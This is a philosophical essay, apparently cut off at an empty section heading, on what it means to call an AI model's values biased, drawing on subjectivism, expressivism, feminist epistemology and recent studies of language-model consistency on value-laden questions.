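Philosophers have long argued about simple subjectivism, a similar view of ethics in general, on which "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". The classic objections to it also work against the claim that "biased values" just means values that differ from the critic's own.

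### Four cases

Someone can sensibly wonder whether her own values are biased, and the deflationary claim can't explain this. Suppose a hospice nurse would rather comfort families than tell them hard truths, and she wonders whether she is biased against candour because her parents hid every illness from her when she was a child. If "biased" just meant "different from my own values", she would be asking whether her values differ from themselves, and she could answer no at once, without the hard thought the question actually requires. A. J. Ayer made the same objection to subjectivism in 1936, when he pointed out that a man doesn't contradict himself if he admits that he sometimes approves of what is wrong. The sceptic can make sense of "I used to be biased" as a comparison of the nurse's old values with her present ones, but she is worried about her present ones.

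The nurse then tries a chatbot that advises families exactly as she would. She learns that the people who rated its answers had upbringings like hers, and concludes that she and the chatbot probably share a bias. The deflationary claim rules this out, because it lets her call a model biased only if its values differ from her own. It also implies that a company could remove a model's bias, as far as she is concerned, by persuading her to agree with the model.

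Values can also differ without anyone suspecting a bias. A man who wants to live near his elderly parents asks a chatbot about a job abroad, and it gives somewhat more weight to his career than he does. He disagrees but finds its view reasonable. The sceptic could limit the claim to differences that the critic disapproves of, but it would still be too broad. If a chatbot insulted everyone equally, users would disapprove of its values without thinking that they favoured anyone.

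In the remaining case, two critics assess a chatbot that advises on policy and gives liberty and equality a weight of 0.5 each. Ingrid would give liberty 0.2 and says the chatbot is biased towards liberty. Paul would give it 0.8 and says the chatbot is biased against liberty. On the sceptic's translation, Ingrid means that the chatbot gives liberty 0.3 more than she would, and Paul means that it gives liberty 0.3 less than he would. Both claims would then be true, and neither critic would have any reason to object to the other's. Yet Ingrid and Paul each think the other is wrong about the direction of the bias. If one technician said that an oximeter read too high at a given saturation and another said that it read too low, at most one of them could be right.

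G. E. Moore raised this objection to subjectivism in 1912. In 1937, Charles Stevenson answered that people can disagree in attitude without contradicting each other, as when one wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. Ingrid and Paul want different chatbots, and they can't both have their way. But the deflationary claim is about what they say, so Stevenson's answer doesn't defend it. If Ingrid were only reporting how the chatbot's values compare with her own, Paul could agree with her report and then argue about what to do.

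This last case is weaker evidence than the others, because people who seem to disagree sometimes discover that they were talking about different things. The nurse's worry about herself is harder to explain away.

### Stronger versions of the claim

A more careful sceptic could say that "biased" means "systematically departs from norms I accept". People don't always live up to the norms they accept, so the nurse's worry makes sense under this definition. She may believe that a patient's own wishes should come first, but notice that she usually guesses what the family wants to hear. She can find the same fault in a chatbot that shares her habit. The man with the job offer no longer counts against the definition either, since his norms may allow advisers to balance career and family in several ways.

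The case of Ingrid and Paul is still a problem if they accept different norms. But critics with opposite politics often share a norm. If both think a chatbot should treat the main parties alike, they can really disagree about whether it does. A more serious limit is that the nurse can't suspect the norms themselves, even though her upbringing may have taught her the wrong ones.

To allow for that, the sceptic could appeal to the norms a critic *would* accept on reflection, if she were calm and well informed. The nurse can then suspect the norms she has now. Ingrid and Paul disagree only if reflection would lead them to the same norms. Otherwise, they are again talking about different things. Whether they disagree today would then depend on the outcome of reflection that neither has completed. And the nurse still couldn't worry about a bias that no amount of reflection would remove, which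 is the difficulty Egan raised for Blackburn.

Expressivists reject the idea that the critic is describing herself. A woman who tells a pollster that she disliked a play has made a statement about herself, which is false if she enjoyed it. If she boos the play instead, she makes her opinion clear without stating anything. In 1990, Allan Gibbard proposed that to call something irrational is to express one's acceptance of norms that rule it out. Applied to bias, his idea would be that a critic who calls a model's values biased is expressing her acceptance of a norm against leaning the way the model does.

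This version works best for the case of Ingrid and Paul, because nobody can consistently accept both of the norms they voice. The nurse can voice a norm against both her own habits and the chatbot's, and the man can accept norms that permit the chatbot's priorities. It is less clear what the nurse is doing when she doubts the norm she voices.

In the 1960s, Peter Geach pressed another problem for expressivists, about sentences that contain an evaluative claim without asserting it. Suppose a hospital manager says, "If the chatbot's values are biased, we shouldn't use it." He hasn't condemned the chatbot, since he may think its values are fine. But "biased" must mean the same in his sentence as in the nurse's statement that the chatbot's values are biased, or he couldn't combine them to conclude that the hospital shouldn't use it. Gibbard and others have offered solutions, but philosophers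 still disagree about whether any of them works.

| "Biased" means | The critic suspects her own values | She shares the model's values and thinks both biased | She accepts different values as unbiased | Critics with opposite values disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from my values | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | No |
| Departs from norms I accept | Yes, but she can't suspect her norms | Yes, with the same limit | Yes | If they accept the same norms |
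| Departs from norms I would accept on reflection | Yes, unless the bias would survive reflection | Yes, with the same limit | Yes | If reflection would bring them together |
| (Voices a norm against such values) | Yes, but doubting the norm is hard to explain | Yes, with the same difficulty | Yes | Yes |

A moral realist can easily explain all four cases, since anyone can be wrong about a fact. But the cases don't prove realism, because expressivists can explain most of them too, and realists still have to say what the moral facts are and how anyone could know them.

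### Why other people look biased

The deflationary claim seemed plausible because people rarely describe values they share as biased. Kelly instead explains this by saying that whom we judge to be biased on a topic depends on what we think about it, which he calls the perspectival character of bias attributions.

A Public Discourse review of Kelly's book describes his example of a devout student who believes his own religion is true but won't say that people with incompatible beliefs are wrong. Kelly thinks this position is unstable, because as long as the student keeps his belief, he has to think the others are mistaken.

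On the norm-theoretic account, a similar argument leads from disagreement to bias. Suppose a spectator at a gymnastics competition scores 20 routines herself, and one judge always gives a certain team about half a point more than she does. If she stands by her scores, she has to think that the judge consistently scored that team too high, which is a systematic departure from the right scores. She doesn't need to know the judge's nationality or motives. Kelly can therefore claim, in *Bias*, that rationality often requires us to regard our opponents as biased, even when we have no idea how they reached their views.

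The requirement applies only if the spectator stands by her scores, which she could decide to revise. It also depends on the pattern of differences. If the judge had scored some of the team's routines half a point higher than she did and others half a point lower, she would have reason to think him careless. A single disagreement commits each person only to thinking that the other is mistaken, so the reviewer for Public Discourse overstates the point in writing that any two people with contrary political views are bound to think each other biased.

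With values, the argument also depends on assuming that one ranking is right and the other wrong. The man with the job offer doesn't assume this, so he can disagree with the chatbot every time without having to call it biased. Ingrid would have to call it biased if she thought 0.2 was the correct weight on liberty, but not if she thought 0.2 was only her preference.

Kelly's view is easy to confuse with the deflationary claim. Suppose your watch shows noon and a colleague's shows 12:10. If you trust yours, you have to conclude that hers is fast, even if you know nothing else about it. But "fast" means ahead of the actual time, not ahead of your watch, which may itself be slow.

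Kelly says that whether someone counts as biased is often relative, but he doesn't mean relative to the critic's values. Frieda saw a man commit a crime and is convinced that he is guilty. That would make her a biased judge at his trial, but not a biased witness. Her bias is relative to her role, and people can agree about that whatever their own values are.

The watches also help explain why people accused of bias so often return the accusation. In an article abstract, Kelly gives the typical reply as "you only think that I'm biased because you're biased!" Your colleague can similarly blame your watch, because if yours is ten minutes slow, an accurate watch will look ten minutes fast to you.

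### The bias blind spot

Psychologists have found that people see bias in others far more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) reviews three explanations for it.

One reason people see more bias in others than in themselves is that they judge others by what they do and themselves by looking inward. People can't feel most of their biases, so someone who looks inward will mainly notice how hard she tried to be fair. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether it would help to let observers read and listen to other people's accounts of their own thoughts. The observers believed these accounts but still attributed more bias to the others than to themselves.

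Another explanation is that people like to think well of themselves. In a 1977 survey, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

The third is what psychologists call naïve realism, the assumption that we see the world as it is and that any informed, objective person would therefore agree with us. In a 2005 experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interest in the US president's actions than students who supported it did.

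Kelly thinks his account explains the blind spot better than naïve realism does, according to Jyoti Kishore's review *Thomas Kelly. Bias* (2024). According to naïve realism, people assume that their own views are unbiased and opposing views are not, which is close to what needed explaining. Kelly's account requires only that people have beliefs. The spectator at the gymnastics competition may find a consistent gap between the judge's scores and the scores she thinks are correct, but she will never find a gap when she checks her own scores this way, just as a watch is never fast when you check it against itself. The account also explains why we see people who share our views as less biased than people who don't.

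If this is right, better psychological training would not give people a reliable view of their own biases. Kelly argued in a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, that introspection is *necessarily* unreliable for this purpose, not merely because of a quirk of human minds. He is more cautious in *In Defense of Bias*, where he accepts, in reply to the philosopher Daniel Greco, that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research. Kelly's account may also be incomplete. College teachers' high opinion of their own work, for example, seems to come more from vanity than from how they compare beliefs.

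The nurse can still suspect herself despite the blind spot. She became suspicious because she remembered how her parents behaved, and she could check her notes to see how often she had delayed bad news. Both are ways of judging herself as she would judge someone else.

### Can a critic argue from "I'm right" to "you're biased"?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick argued about politics at length, patiently and with open minds, but never agreed. Putnam eventually decided that a complex of emotions and judgements kept Nozick from a certain kind of sensitivity about politics. Ballantyne uses this example to ask when it is reasonable to dismiss people's views as biased.

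Putnam might have reasoned that he was right, so Nozick was wrong, and that since Nozick was clever and well informed, the cause must be bias. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it could be used against any opponent, including one who knows far more than we do. Anyone who relied on it would never have to change her mind. A better basis would be evidence that everyone would have to accept, such as the evidence against people who think the earth is flat. But Ballantyne doubts that Putnam and Nozick had such evidence, and most disputes about a chatbot's values are like theirs.

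Ballantyne finds an example from David Christensen more promising. At a school music contest, you think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man in the next seat thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You now have a reason, independent of your own view of the performances, to discount his opinion. Ballantyne adds that even this reason can fail. If the father judges music contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students, you can't simply assume that he is biased.

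Another philosopher, Richard Fumerton, has written that he can partly discount the disagreement of respected colleagues because he thinks he knows himself better than many of them do. Ballantyne compares him to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning, and if it has, her fuel calculations will still seem good to her. In an early experiment in a low-pressure chamber, two scientists turned blue and could hardly stand, but when their colleagues let air back in, one of the two wrote an indignant note complaining that someone had turned the tap. The pilot can't rule out such a condition by checking how clear-headed she feels. She needs an instrument, and many pilots carry a pulse oximeter. Ballantyne argues that anyone who knows about the bias blind spot similarly needs a reason to trust her own neutrality that doesn't come from introspection.

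Kelly and Ballantyne can both be right so far. If the spectator at the gymnastics competition stands by her scores, she has to think the judge is biased, as Kelly claims. It doesn't follow that she can defend her scores by pointing to the judge's bias, since she inferred the bias from those scores.

But according to *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (Matheson, 2024), Kelly also makes the bolder claim that a person who is in fact unbiased can rely on that fact to conclude that someone who disagrees with her is biased. This begs the question, because her opponent denies that she is unbiased. Kelly answers that some question-begging reasoning is permissible, and that a person in a good situation can know things that a person in a bad one can't. For instance, it seems that someone who is awake can know that she is, even though a dreamer might be just as confident.

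Matheson argues that both of these parallels face serious obstacles, and that Kelly gives too little weight to what philosophers call the new evil demon intuition. In the thought experiment behind it, a demon gives someone experiences exactly like yours. All her beliefs about her surroundings are false, but most people feel that she is as reasonable as you are. If so, a biased person may be as reasonable in standing firm as an unbiased person whose situation seems the same from the inside.

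The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related objection, using the example of a man called Truenorth who was born with a reliable inner compass but has no evidence that he has one. Blindfolded and spun around at a party, he points north ten times out of ten, and nobody tells him he was right. The reviewer thinks Truenorth is no more rational in trusting his answers than someone who guessed correctly. Likewise, a person may be free of bias but have no good reason to believe it.

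In his reply, *Bias Defended* (2024), Kelly stands by the claim that an unbiased believer is generally in a stronger position to resist such doubts than a biased one. The claim is easier to defend with the word "generally", since a particular unbiased person may be no better placed than her opponent. It is also plausible that unbiased people will often have followed the evidence more carefully, which would give them better reasons as well as truer beliefs. But two people who disagree can't tell from this which of them is unbiased, and both will find Kelly's conclusion encouraging. The philosopher Diego Machuca favours suspending judgement, because he thinks we usually know too little about our own reliability, or our opponents', to settle the disagreement by trusting ourselves.

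Kelly finds it depressing that, on his account, people with accurate views on a topic will tend to choose reliable sources, which improve their views further, while people with biased views will tend to choose sources that make their views worse. If the nurse judges chatbots by how well their advice matches her own, she will trust the ones whose advice contains the same mistakes as hers.

### Meaning, truth and evidence

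The claim that "biased values" just means values that differ from the critic's own conflates three questions that have different answers. Suppose a critic calls a chatbot biased against families because it tells dying patients the truth even when their relatives object.

The critic means, roughly, that the chatbot consistently gives families' wishes less weight than it should, or, if expressivists are right, she is voicing a norm against doing so. What would make her charge true depends on what determines how much weight families should get. That might be facts about people's interests, the agreement of some group, or nothing at all. She bases the charge on the chatbot's answers and her own opinion of what families deserve.

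When a critic calls an AI's values biased, her own opinion is part of her evidence. The sceptic mistakes it for part of what she means. Someone would make the same mistake if they noticed that people judge other watches by their own and concluded that "fast" means "ahead of mine".

Whether any values are objectively biased is a separate question from what "biased values" means. Someone who accepts Mackie's error theory can say that no chatbot's values are objectively biased and still reject the sceptic's claim that "biased values" just means values that differ from the critic's own.

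As a claim about evidence, however, the sceptic's view is often nearly correct. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) opens with examples of controversies, including two about Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. One is how far a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced him, and the other is whether the decision was morally justified. A historian who found a frank letter from Truman in an archive might settle the question about his motives. But she and anyone she argued with could read every letter he wrote and still be unsure whether he was justified.

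A critic whose only evidence is her own opinion therefore gives others little reason to accept her charge. People who share her opinion of families could have reached the same conclusion by reading the chatbot's answers, and everyone else has learned only that she disagrees with the chatbot. She would do better with evidence like the news that the man in the next seat is Aksel's father. If a drug company had built a health chatbot that consistently favored pills over exercise, people could reasonably distrust that preference before forming any opinion about pills. They would still have to find out whether the chatbot was wrong, because a company that profits from a pill may still be right that patients should take it.

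## If all values come from somewhere, can any be singled out as biased?

The drug company's chatbot is an extreme case, but every AI model is shaped by its developers' values, through the text, raters and specification they choose. Critics often conclude from this alone that a model's values are biased. By that standard, a critic's own values would be biased too, because parents, teachers and friends shaped them, and so would the values of any model she liked better.

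### When an origin counts against a value

Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of arguing against smoking bans on the grounds that Nazi Germany had one. The Nazi ban is no reason to doubt that smoking is harmful, since people would have found the evidence of harm even if the Nazi party had never existed.

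In *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, Ward connects the fallacy with a distinction, associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, between how people arrive at a belief and what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dozing by the fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was not evidence for this shape, but chemists later confirmed it by other means.

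Ignoring origins altogether would be just as mistaken. An online essay, *The Genetic Fallacy*, uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. A player who can't work out why its suggested move is good may still trust the move, because she knows how the program searches through possible games. If she learned that Deep Blue had picked the move at random, she would lose her reason to play it, although it might still be the best move.

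An origin matters because it can tell us whether the result would have been different if it had been wrong. Suppose a patient thinks it equally likely that a pill or exercise would help her more. She consults an adviser who, she believes, would recommend the pill 90% of the time if the pill was better and 30% of the time if exercise was better. If the adviser recommends the pill, her confidence in it should rise to

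(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Then she discovers that the adviser is the drug company's chatbot, which recommends the pill 95% of the time in either case. The same calculation now gives 50%, which is where she started. Learning of the company's interest removes her evidence for the pill but gives her no evidence against it.

Knowing about an interest like this tells a patient more when the interest affects many answers. If the chatbot recommends pills for a hundred different conditions, and exercise would be better for some of them, it must be wrong about those, and each of those errors favours pills. The patient can work this out without knowing which conditions they are.

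The same reasoning sometimes applies to values. Suppose a company's lawyers fear lawsuits and insist that its chatbot tell every patient everything. If the right amount to say depends on what each patient wants to know, the rule will be wrong for some patients, always by telling them too much. But a critic who argues this way has already assumed that the right amount varies, which is itself a claim about values.

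It is also harder to tell when an influence on values has nothing to do with whether they are justified. We can imagine that the pill doesn't work and ask whether the chatbot would still recommend it, but it is much harder to imagine a world just like ours except that honesty doesn't matter. It is more practical to ask whether the people who shaped the model would have changed course if they had heard a good objection. As Rolin describes in *Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has proposed a similar test for science, in which values have a legitimate role as long as they don't "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Researchers who want to end sexual violence have a strong moral commitment, but that gives them a reason to find out how much violence there is, not to pretend that it has stopped.

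A team might instead write candour into its specification after listening to patients, and would have written something else if the patients had disagreed. We have more reason to trust that team's choice than the lawyers'. But the two chatbots might give identical advice, and if their values are the same, they are equally far from the right values.

### The bias paradox

Feminist philosophers faced a general version of this problem. Antony describes how women who entered universities in the 1980s found contempt for women in the writings of Aristotle, Rousseau and Kant. Some responded by cutting out the offensive passages and keeping the rest. But many feminists thought the problem extended beyond those passages, and some criticised the ideal of objectivity itself. They argued that everyone sees the world from a particular place in it, and that only men whom other people fed and nursed could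 imagine having a "view from nowhere".

Antony saw that critics who reject impartiality as an ideal will find it hard to say what is wrong with male partiality. They could still blame the men for failing to notice that their views were partial. But if everyone's views are partial, the critics need to explain why the men's views were distorted.

Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, sets the problem out in premises. Adapted to AI, they would be:

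1. Every set of values reflects somebody's position.
2. Some sets of values are less distorted than others.
3. If every set of values reflects somebody's position, nobody can know that some are less distorted than others.

A critic might say that no AI model is neutral, that only a neutral judge could identify a biased one, and that a particular model is biased. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, as Engqvist says of his own version, but a critic who accepts all three is asserting something she says nobody can know.

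Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, argues that the problem affects not only feminists but anyone who rejects absolute impartiality, because they seem to have to either bring it back or accept that anything goes. She briefly outlines a solution in which rationality has both subjective and objective elements, but Engqvist reports that she never fully developed it.

If Heikes is right, critics of AI have to address the paradox too, not just feminist philosophers. But "no model is neutral" can mean either that perfect impartiality is unattainable or that impartiality isn't even the right ideal. Critics who mean only the first can still say that one model is more impartial than another. Nobody has ever drawn a perfectly straight line, yet we can tell that a line drawn with a ruler is straighter than one drawn freehand. The paradox is a problem for critics who reject the ideal itself, and they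 need some other way to rank models.

### Ways out of the paradox

Antony's own solution is to judge a bias by how it works in its setting. She discusses the claim that most women value family over career, which she thinks is probably true. Using it to explain why elite universities have so few women scientists suggests that women are simply like that, and draws attention away from the rules and expectations that make women choose between family and career. The same claim may do no harm in a table of survey results.

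On this view, a critic could say that a chatbot's candour works badly in a particular hospital, for instance because patients read its answers at night with no nurse to talk to, but she couldn't conclude that the model is biased wherever people use it. She would also need a reason to count what happens in the hospital as bad. This is easier with beliefs, because a habit of thought that produces false beliefs has gone wrong. With values, Antony relies on justice, and a developer with a different idea of justice could accept her whole account and still reject the critic's complaint.

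Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, looks for objectivity in communities rather than individuals. Rolin lists her four conditions: a scientific community must have public places for criticism, respond to it, share some standards, and give its members equal intellectual authority except where their expertise differs. People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so a community with varied members is more likely to find its harmful biases.

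A critic who follows Longino could complain that a developer's values have not faced the kind of criticism that would reveal their faults. The critic could check whether the developer publishes its specification, gives outsiders a way to object to it, and has ever changed it in response. The complaint would be a fair one about how the developer chose its values, but it wouldn't show which of them were wrong.

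Rolin also reports two objections. The first is that an account of ideal communities doesn't much help feminist scientists whose communities are far from ideal. The second is that racists could use Longino's conditions to demand a hearing. If only a few scientists in a community hold racist views, they can argue that they are a neglected minority and that hearing them would make the community more objective. To refuse them, the community would need a reason other than the value of diversity.

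Antony accepts Longino's model but argues that the interests should be diverse rather than the beliefs. A drug company could ask Catholics and atheists, nurses and patients to review its chatbot, but if they all owned shares in the company, they would have the same reason to overlook its tendency to recommend pills. Under Antony's version, a critic could object that everyone who shaped an AI model stood to gain from the same answer. That would give the critic a reason to distrust the model, as the patient had when she learned who had made her adviser, but it wouldn't show that the model had made an error.

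According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, Rolin argued in 2006 that the paradox arises only if a standard of impartiality has to rest on basic beliefs that don't depend on anyone's social position. She replaced that assumption with a form of contextualism, borrowed from the philosopher Michael Williams, in which people are entitled to hold some beliefs by default but must defend or change them if challenged. The standards for judging a challenge are also default beliefs in that context, so people can use them without stepping outside every social position.

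This describes fairly well how arguments about a chatbot can make progress. Suppose a critic and the developer both assume that a dying patient's own wishes matter. If the critic points out that the chatbot never asks what the patient wants to know, she can call its values biased against patients' wishes, and the developer has to answer. But if the developer thinks that families should decide, the critic has to challenge that belief first, and the two may share too few assumptions for her to succeed.

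Some philosophers call Rolin's view relativist. She replies that people can't believe whatever they like if they have to answer challenges. Engqvist still thinks a belief can be justified in this sense and wrong about the world, since a community might never think of the challenge that would expose its mistake.

He tries to close that gap with a story about two employees of one company. Magnus, a white executive from a wealthy family, says skin colour doesn't affect anyone's chance of becoming chief executive, because he knows his colleagues and trusts them to be fair. Henry, a person of colour who cleans the company's floors and went to a school with hardly any trained teachers, says it does, because many people like him never get the education the job requires. Each man's belief fits his other beliefs, which Engqvist calls subjective justification. But only Henry's reasons lead towards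 the truth, so only he is objectively justified. Social position affects what both men believe, but Henry is still better placed to know whether skin colour affects who can become chief executive.

Engqvist's distinction shows that the first two premises of the paradox are compatible, but only if Magnus has missed a fact about promotion. Engqvist assumes a reality independent of us. Few people would dispute that assumption about a company's promotions, but people do dispute it about values. A moral realist could say that a developer had missed a fact about values, as Magnus missed one about promotion. Other critics would have to show that the developer had missed an ordinary fact, such as how often patients regret not being told.

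Anderson and some other feminist philosophers go further and propose testing values against experience. Anderson thinks our emotional responses to events can be evidence for or against a value judgement. For example, a developer who prized candour might change her mind after seeing it hurt several families. Miriam Solomon, who is sympathetic to the approach, warns that such tests in science show whether values are fruitful, not whether they are morally correct. Bad values have sometimes led to good science, and vice versa. Similarly, a model could make excellent predictions about patients and still treat them badly.

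### Asking where a model speaks from

Another response to the paradox is to stop calling models biased. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that the word implies that an unbiased position exists, which they deny. They would ask "where is this spoken from?" instead of "is this biased?" They call the answer positionality, meaning the social and institutional position from which someone speaks, and they treat it as something to state and contest. Social scientists already publish statements of this kind. A sociologist who studies miners might tell her readers that her father was a miner and that a mining company pays for her research.

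Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of an online service that requires users to give their real names. A critic might find that the service rejects unusual names more often and call this bias. The service could then enforce its rule evenly, but that would leave open what a real name is, who decides, and whether the service needs the rule at all. They think it is more accurate to say that the service has taken a position on names, and they think people should argue about that position.

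They describe a language model's position as built up in layers, from the training text, the raters and specification, the deploying company's instructions, and the conversation. At each layer they distinguish the makers' own position, the behaviour the makers intended, and what the system does. These can differ. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text for training models, tried to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed African American English and LGBTQ text. Someone who asked only about the makers' opinions might never have discovered this.

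The layers also make it harder to identify a single position as the model's. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a finding that how the context is framed explains about 90% of the variation in answers to a political quiz. If that holds more generally, critics who object to an answer should find out how much of it came from the question before they blame the developers.

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests almost the opposite, that a language model might offer a "view from everywhere". He starts from John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Since they can't favour themselves, their choice should be fair. Real people can't forget who they are, but a language model has no childhood, wealth or nationality to forget, and it learned from the writing of people in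 very many positions. Neuman suggests that a model might therefore approach impartiality by combining many identities, instead of removing them as Rawls proposed.

Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and proposes ways to test it. Researchers could describe an imaginary society of Orins, Belans and Taves, specify each group's income and health, and ask a model to choose between policies. Then they could replace the invented names with those of real groups. If the model's choices changed, it would be responding to the names and not to who was worse off. He reports no results from such tests.

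Even if a model passes, an important question remains open, because impartial choosers can disagree. Suppose the three groups are the same size and a model has to choose between two policies.

| Invented incomes | Orins | Belans | Taves | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Policy 2 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Neuman points out that the economist John Harsanyi also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but gave them an equal chance of being anyone and had them maximise their expected welfare. If we treat income as a measure of welfare, Harsanyi's chooser takes Policy 1, which has the higher average. Rawls gives priority to the worst off, which favours Policy 2. Neither choice would change if the groups swapped names, so we can't decide between them by ignoring identity.

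Murray-Rust and colleagues reply to Neuman that his "everywhere" is a sample from particular texts, which particular raters and companies then filtered and shaped. They call it "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Neuman concedes most of this. He says that affluent, literate people produce more of the world's text, and that a model that constantly appeals to rights and inclusion may simply reflect the professional culture of its makers. Adding more voices helps only if they don't all err in the same way, just as averaging the readings of a thousand oximeters won't correct an error they all share. Developers could give neglected voices more weight, but they would have to decide whether to weight them by population, expertise or past exclusion, and Neuman says there is no neutral answer.

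The linguist Poibeau argues in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models* that developers need a norm to measure bias against if they want to remove it, and that no such norm exists for opinions, tastes and preferences. For example, Europeans and Americans understand freedom of expression differently. Even a filter for "good quality" text tends to favour the way educated and wealthy people write. He concludes that removing bias expresses a point of view, and that the same techniques could be used to put an ideology into a model.

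Poibeau wants developers to disclose their filters and document their data instead of promising a model without bias. He also wants them to sort biases by application, eliminating those that break legal or ethical limits and only softening those that reflect opinion. Both proposals are sensible, but the second needs a norm. The law can supply one in some cases. In the rest, someone has to decide which views are mere opinion and which are beyond the limit, and Poibeau says there is no universal standard for that kind of judgement.

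### What a position leaves out

Openness about a position doesn't make the position acceptable. A health chatbot might open every conversation by explaining that an insurance company built it and that it prefers cheap treatments to effective ones. Patients would benefit from being able to take this into account, but most would still object to the preference. A hospice charity's chatbot might disclose just as much about its priorities and give them nothing to object to. Positionality describes both chatbots accurately, but they differ in whether their priorities are defensible.

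Murray-Rust and colleagues retell a story in which a girl sees a statue of a man whipping a lion and tells her mother that it's wrong, because everybody knows a man can't do that. Her mother answers that a man made the statue. That explains the mistake, but the girl had already found it from what she knew about lions. A lion that carved an accurate statue of itself winning would have had just as partial a position, so the sculptor's position alone doesn't show that a statue is wrong.

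Proponents of positionality could reply that they offer it as a way to diagnose models and open them to challenge, not to judge them. A user who knows that a company chose a chatbot's priorities can ask the company to defend them, which she can't do if she takes them for common sense. That is a good reason to ask whose values a model reflects. But once the company has defended its choices, someone still has to decide whether the defence is any good.

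Their own complaint about language models also relies on a standard. They say that the models have a "credibility excess", meaning that people believe them more than they should. Anyone who claims this has to say how much belief a model deserves. For factual questions, researchers can count how often the model is right, but for advice about what to tell a dying patient, they would first have to know how good the advice was.

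## Which charges of value bias can be shown without knowing the right values?

A critic can find some faults in a chatbot's advice without being able to judge how good the advice is, much as Regnault could find faults in thermometers without knowing the temperature of the bath. She can compare the chatbot's answers with each other, or with statements from the chatbot or its developer.

Four tests work like this. The table gives an invented failure of each by a hospital's chatbot.

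| Test | Reference standard | Invented failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does a judgement change with an irrelevant feature? | The model's answer to a relevantly similar case | It recommends candour only for patients in odd-numbered rooms |
| Does a choice contradict a principle the model states? | That principle | It says patients' wishes come first, then follows the family's |
| Do its values depart from the developer's specification? | The published document | The document forbids it to promote the company's clinics, and it promotes them |
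| Do its values influence an answer it presents as neutral? | Its answer to the same question with different stakes | It rates a drug as more effective when the profits go to charity |

### Changing a detail that shouldn't matter

The test for irrelevant features relies on the symmetry norm. Suppose critics give a chatbot 100 pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex, and in 20 pairs one patient gets franker advice than the other. If that patient is the man in ten pairs and the woman in ten, the chatbot is unreliable but favours neither sex. If it is the man in 19 of the 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, because 20 tosses of a fair coin split that unevenly only about once in 25,000 times. The critics can then call the chatbot biased without knowing how frank a doctor should be.

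People can object to a pattern of answers even if every answer was acceptable by itself. For example, a pluralist may think candour and comfort were both reasonable in all 20 cases, and still object that men consistently got one and women the other.

How much a model's answers vary is separate from which way they lean. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) studied the variation by putting about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. They rephrased the questions, asked related ones, switched between multiple-choice and open-ended forms, and translated them between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. On their scale, 0 means identical answers, and a model that completely reverses its answer to a two-way question scores about 0.46. Across related questions on US topics, Llama 3 averaged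 0.19 and human participants 0.29. Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia.

Moore and colleagues point out that some of that variation may be reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is immoral without wanting to ban it. They also say consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a model could be consistent about the wrong values.

Moore goes further in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024). He calls the models "incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics" and suggests that people therefore shouldn't call them biased. He is right that we can learn little from one answer to one wording. But a model can be both inconsistent and biased, as was the chatbot that was franker with men in 19 pairs. Similarly, an oximeter whose readings scatter widely can still read too high on average.

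To separate the effect of a changed detail from ordinary variation in the answers, researchers also have to repeat the unchanged question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. But verdicts also differed in 4–13% of cases when nothing had changed, so the edits may have had hardly any effect. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3% of the verdicts.

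The wording and structure of the prompt mattered even more. Structured prompts that differed only in details such as where the instructions appeared, or whether the model gave its explanation before its verdict, produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. Verdicts flip most easily on disputes where nobody is to blame, and the sample contained as many of these as of any other kind, so agreement on a typical dispute may be higher.

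Irrelevant details can also push judgements in one direction. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to follow a moral rule. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Unpleasant stories reduced its probability of following the rule by more than 30% on average, even in easy cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered that probability, so the extra text itself may explain part of the drop. In GPT-4.1, by far the largest model tested, the stories had no significant effect on judgements of other people's behaviour.

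### Which details don't matter?

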